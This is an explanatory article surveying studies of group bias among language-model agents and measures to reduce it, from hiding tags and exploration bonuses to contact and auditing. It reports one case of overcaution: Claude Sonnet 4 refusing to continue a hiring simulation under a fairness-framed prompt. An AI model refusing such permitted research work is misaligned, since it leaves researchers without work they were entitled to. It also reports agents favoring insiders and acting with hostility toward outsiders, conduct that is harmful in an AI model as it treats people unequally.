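If agents influence one another, homophily could produce in-group copying even when they give every message equal weight, because an agent that follows mostly similar accounts has mostly similar accounts to copy. The operator of a network could test for influence by assigning each agent's feed at random, so that agents don't choose whom they read. If agents then grew more like the accounts in their own feed than like other accounts, that would be evidence of influence. If the random feeds contained equal numbers of posts from each group, the operator could also see whether agents still learned more from their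 own group.

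## What reduces group bias among agents

Assigning feeds at random changes which others an agent can copy, so it could limit group bias as well as help measure it. Developers can also intervene earlier, before an agent sees a tag or forms a starting bias, or later, by removing whatever sustains the bias. Researchers have tested interventions at each of these stages but seldom on the same agents, so it is unclear how well the interventions would work together.

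### Hiding the tag

The simplest measure is to leave group labels out of the prompt. Favoritism was about zero without labels in Lee's simulations, and close to zero when Lei and colleagues hid their agents' personas. Hiding labels works only if nothing else reveals the groups. Most of Chen's agents still recognized insiders by their handles, because the agents' logs listed each peer's group.

Giving everyone a new handle would prevent this, but agents could no longer look up how a particular partner had behaved. Such individual records are valuable, since they led most of Chen's stronger models to prefer a generous outsider to a stingy insider. It may be better to keep the handles and delete the groups from the log. Even then, if A1, A3 and A7 always give to one another, an agent could infer the groups.

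Other tags are harder to remove. Writing style, for example, is visible in every message. A developer could have one model rewrite all messages in the same style, but this would add a step to every exchange and might change what a message means. Hiding a tag can also make coordination harder. If red and blue agents use different data formats, an agent that can't see color will choose the wrong format more often.

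### Telling agents to ignore the tag

Because agents sometimes need to know who is speaking, Lei and colleagues tested three prompts that left the personas visible, using GPT-4o and exam questions from MMLU-Pro. They measured how much more often an agent adopted a wrong answer from an insider than from an outsider. Without these prompts, the gap was 4.3 percentage points when the insider's persona was only slightly more similar to the agent's than the outsider's was, and 20.8 points when the insider's persona was almost the same as the agent's and the outsider's was completely unrelated.

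The simplest prompt instructed the agent to keep its persona but judge answers only by whether they were correct. Another had it list reasons each peer might be wrong, then reasons each might be right, before deciding. The last had it imagine the views of a neutral logician and a skeptic, then combine them with its own and its peers' views.

All three methods reduced the bias. The simple instruction worked best and took fewer steps than the other two, which each needed three per question. The imaginary advisors helped least, perhaps because the final step asked the agent to consider its own persona's perspective again.

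The instruction may work less well when agents divide resources. The analysis included only questions that the agent had answered correctly on its own, so an agent that ignored its peers' identities could return to its first answer. An agent dividing points between two strangers has no correct answer to return to.

### Filtering the training text

Developers could also try to prevent a model from learning group loyalty. Hu and colleagues tested this with a small version of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. Further training on partisan Twitter posts normally widened the model's gaps between "we" and "they" in both positive and negative sentences. In separate runs, the researchers removed half or all of the positive sentences about the in-group, the negative sentences about the out-group, or both from the training data.

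Removing half of either kind made little difference, but removing all of one kind helped more. Removing all of both kinds reduced the two gaps to about the original model's level or below, and the gap in positive sentences almost disappeared. A partial filter may therefore help little, because a model can learn the same pattern from half as many examples.

The full filter also removed the model's general tendency to write positive sentences, a side effect a developer might not want. The experiment shows only that filtering can stop further training from adding bias, not that it would work on the far larger body of text from which a model first learns language. The filter targeted the same feature that the test measured, the sentiment of sentences about "us" and "them", so a model could pass the test and still give its own group more points.

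### Making a decision-maker explore

A model with no initial bias can still develop one from early experience, as models did in a hiring game designed by Wu and colleagues. On their stratification index, where a higher score means more sorting, random hiring scored 0.25, people scored 0.84, and the leading models averaged 1.39. The researchers tried several ways to lower the models' scores.

Step-by-step reasoning lowered the index in most leading models, but the drop was often small enough to be due to chance. All the models still sorted the groups far more than random hiring would.

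Raising the temperature, which makes a model's word choices more random, also did little. At a temperature of 1.5, the change was not statistically significant for Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o or Llama 4 Maverick. Qwen 2.5 72B improved, but only to 0.91. When the researchers combined a high temperature with step-by-step reasoning, the models produced gibberish after seven to ten rounds. Lei and colleagues found no systematic link between temperature and favoritism at settings from 0 to 1.

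This is less surprising if the models are already nearly certain whom to hire. Suppose a model picks Tufas for a job 99% of the time at a temperature of 1, and splits the other 1% evenly among the three remaining groups. At a temperature of 1.5, it would still pick Tufas about 94% of the time.

Making success rarer had a larger effect, because failures give the consultant a reason to try another group. When only 10% of hires succeeded, Llama 4 Maverick's index was 1.23 if it answered directly but 0.31 if it reasoned first. Only GPT-4o, when answering directly, and Claude Sonnet 4, when reasoning first, scored below random hiring.

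A developer can't make real workers fail more often, so Wu and colleagues also tried more realistic success rates. They asked GPT-4o what share of the population could succeed in each job and used its answers, which ranged from 6% to 87%. With these rates, GPT-4o's index was 0.82 when it answered directly and 0.60 when it reasoned first.

### Giving the model more information

Details about individuals can also make a model rely less on group labels. Wu and colleagues tested this in the version of the task where models assign refugees to Canadian cities. They added one or two facts about each person and measured how much less the models sorted people by ethnicity.

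| Added information | Average fall in the stratification index |
|---|---|
| Age | 0.43 |
| Education | 0.59 |
| Age and education | 0.70 |
| Hair color | 0.25 |
| Tattoo shape | 0.44 |
| Hair color and tattoo shape | 0.42 |

Most models came close to random assignment when they had enough relevant information, but Gemini and Claude stayed at around 0.7.

These figures may overstate the benefit. The program assigned ages and education levels at random, so neither predicted who would do well. A model that came to favor young graduates for Toronto would sort less by ethnicity but would have a new, unfounded bias based on age and education. The index would still show an improvement, because it measures only sorting by ethnicity. A developer who adds personal details should therefore check for bias based on those details too.

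### Paying for variety

Wu and colleagues also varied the consultant's prompt. In the first version they told it to try to be fair, in the second they described it as an assistant that values equality and fairness, and in the third they said that the city had a shared norm of valuing diversity. These versions sometimes helped, but much less than a fourth, in which they offered a bonus for varied hiring. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to continue when given the second version.

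The bonus for hiring someone was

1 / (1 + n)

where n is the number of people from the same group already hired for that type of job. The first Tufa hired for a type therefore brings a bonus of 1, the second ½ and the third ⅓. The consultant receives this on top of the usual point for a successful hire.

With the bonus, every model except Gemini, which remained biased, scored below both random hiring and people offered the same bonus. A consultant that spread ten vacancies of each type as evenly as possible over the four groups would score about 0.03, well below random hiring.

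Wu and colleagues argue that models pursue fairness far more effectively when it is a concrete, measurable part of their goal. The arithmetic supports this. In the original game, the model gains nothing by trying other groups. With the bonus and the usual 90% success rate, a consultant would earn:

| Way of hiring | Expected successes | Total bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group for each job type | 36 | 11.7 | 47.7 |
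| As evenly as possible | 36 | 26.7 | 62.7 |

The bonus also rewards exploration from the second hire onward. Suppose a consultant has hired one successful Tufa doctor and expects another Tufa to succeed 90% of the time. A second Tufa would be worth 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4 points. The first Aima would bring a bonus of 1, so the Aima is the better hire if the consultant thinks that doctor's chance of success is above 40%. A request to be fair doesn't change this calculation, and the consultant may even think it fair to keep hiring from the group that has done best so far.

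This may also explain why a simple instruction worked for Lei and colleagues but not here. Their agents could see what to ignore, namely the resemblance between a peer's persona and their own, whereas the consultant's bias comes from a series of hires that each seem reasonable.

When groups really do differ, the bonus can lead to worse hiring. Wu and colleagues secretly matched each group to the job type it was best at, and found that the bonus could reduce the number of successful hires. As a rough illustration, suppose four groups succeed 90%, 85%, 80% and 75% of the time in a given type of job. Always hiring the best group would produce 36 successes in 40 rounds, while hiring evenly would produce 33. Developers may not know in advance whether such differences exist.

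If tags are truly arbitrary, the bonus doesn't reduce the number of successes, which makes it attractive for teams of agents that choose their own partners. But it hasn't been shown to reduce loyalty to an agent's own group, because the consultant in the hiring game didn't belong to any of the groups.

### Limiting what agents can copy

Agents that start without bias still need protection from biased examples. GPT-6 Astra treated groups equally in Chen's live societies but copied favoritism from a scripted history. One remedy is to show new agents examples of equal treatment, since none of Chen's models showed much favoritism after seeing a history of this kind. But a log with only favorable examples could keep agents from learning which partners are unreliable, and its effect might fade once they saw biased behavior.

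Warning agents that an example is uninformative may not stop them from copying it. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, gave ChatGPT-4o and Qwen reports of biased human behavior in four studies of economic decisions. The models copied the behavior even though the reports clearly gave no indication of individuals' preferences.

Yechiam and Tarabeih add that scientific papers about biases can become self-fulfilling prophecies for language models. Filtering hostile posts out of the training text but keeping descriptions of the minimal group experiment might leave a model with an example to copy, but removing the descriptions as well could make the model worse at recognizing bias.

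Developers can also let agents copy from the whole population instead of only their own group. In the simulation by Whitaker and colleagues, this reduced average prejudice but made the results less consistent, and it could spread prejudice from a minority to the majority. Wider copying can also help agents settle on one favored color, as in the hierarchies studied by Jensen and colleagues. These results come from simple simulations with hand-written rules. To control copying among language-model agents, a developer would have to control whose messages and records they see.

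### Contact between groups

Contact could weaken a bias that agents already have. In *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict*, Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) simulated a virtual town where 25 language-model agents, split into two minimal groups, made their own plans, met and talked over three simulated days. Depending on the condition, the agents were repeatedly told that the other group did or did not threaten their safety and resources, or their values and traditions.

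Agents that had more non-hostile contact with the other group in one hour committed fewer hostile acts against it in the next. The coefficient was −0.46. In the type of statistical model used, this means that each additional unit of contact multiplies the expected number of hostile acts by

e^(−0.46) ≈ 0.63

which is a reduction of 37%. The practical size of the effect depends on how much contact one unit represents. The analysis allowed for the agents' earlier hostility, the threat they perceived, the time and lasting differences between agents.

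The researchers did not assign this contact. The threat conditions did not predict it, so low threat alone does not explain it. But an agent that planned a peaceful afternoon might chat with outsiders and also not attack them, without the chat causing the restraint. Assigning meetings at random would test whether contact itself reduces hostility. The study also measured hostile acts, and an agent that stops attacking outsiders may still give more to its own group.

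Assigned contact eliminated the bias in one of the layouts Köster and colleagues tested, but their agents were reinforcement learners in a small game and could not choose whom they met. Language-model agents that choose their own partners might avoid outsiders unless the system requires or rewards meeting them.

An easier precaution is to avoid describing other groups as threats. In the virtual town, telling agents that the other group threatened their safety or resources increased hostility more than telling them it threatened their values. A developer who tries to motivate a team of agents by describing another team as a danger to its computing budget could cause similar hostility.

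### Mixing partners without losing cooperation

In the simulation by Whitaker and colleagues, regular mixing between groups kept prejudice near zero because agents depended on outsiders. But more play within groups raised both cooperation and prejudice, so a developer who looked only at total cooperation might choose to separate the groups.

Mixing groups can also destroy the cooperation that a developer wants to extend to everyone. When Hammond and Axelrod's agents, which had no reputations, met partners at random, most became universal defectors. Whitaker and colleagues' agents had reputations and could cooperate widely even with little in-group play. Mixing is therefore safer when all groups can see the same record of who has helped whom. Shared records also prevent the favoritism that can arise when each group keeps its own, as in the model by Kawakatsu and colleagues. However, they reduce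 privacy, and an error in a shared record affects how everyone treats an agent. So far, the evidence for combining mixing with shared records comes only from simple simulations and mathematical models.

Adding outsiders to a team of language-model agents may not be enough to reduce group bias. Lei and colleagues gave GPT-4o four peers at a time. One wrong insider alongside three correct outsiders misled the agent more often than three wrong outsiders alongside one correct insider.

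### Auditing who receives each action

None of these measures is reliable enough to replace audits. An audit must record who receives each action, because the discrimination in Lee's simulations was not visible in the totals alone.

Auditors also need a standard for how large a difference is acceptable. US employment regulators have one for hiring, described in eWeek's *Stanford Study*. A selection process has "adverse impact" if it selects members of a race, sex or ethnic group at less than four fifths of the rate for the most-selected group. Some favoritism among agents would pass this standard. Lee's Llama agents complimented about 91% of insiders and 79% of outsiders, a ratio of 0.87, which passes even though the difference was large enough to create a gap in trust.

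An audit can also miss bias if it combines different kinds of decisions. In the hiring game, each group could receive ten of the 40 jobs even if every doctor were a Tufa and every janitor a Weki. Only a separate count for each type of job would show that bias.

Stanford (2026) reports that an audit of 4 million job applications screened with an AI-based tool found bias against Black and Asian candidates. In some cases, the tool also rejected the same candidate for several jobs more often than would be expected if each company had assessed the candidate separately. According to eWeek, 156 employers shared 42 models, and the data predate the rapid growth in AI use that followed ChatGPT. The same problem could arise if many agents run on one model, although the audit did not involve language-model agents with arbitrary tags.

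Suppose three employers each reject half of all applicants. If their decisions are independent, one applicant in eight is rejected by all three. If they use the same model and it always makes the same decision about a given applicant, half are rejected by all three. Each employer's own records would show a 50% rejection rate in both cases, so auditors need to compare results across organizations.

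The researchers don't yet know why the screening tool was biased. Auditors of language-model agents can investigate causes more directly by repeating a decision with only the recipient's group label changed. If the action changes consistently over many repetitions, the label must be responsible. The auditors can then remove the agent's log and repeat the comparison to see how much of the bias depends on the agent's history. These tests require extra model calls, a complete record of what the agent saw, and knowledge of who belongs to which group. A developer who hides labels from the agents should therefore keep them in a separate record for the auditors.
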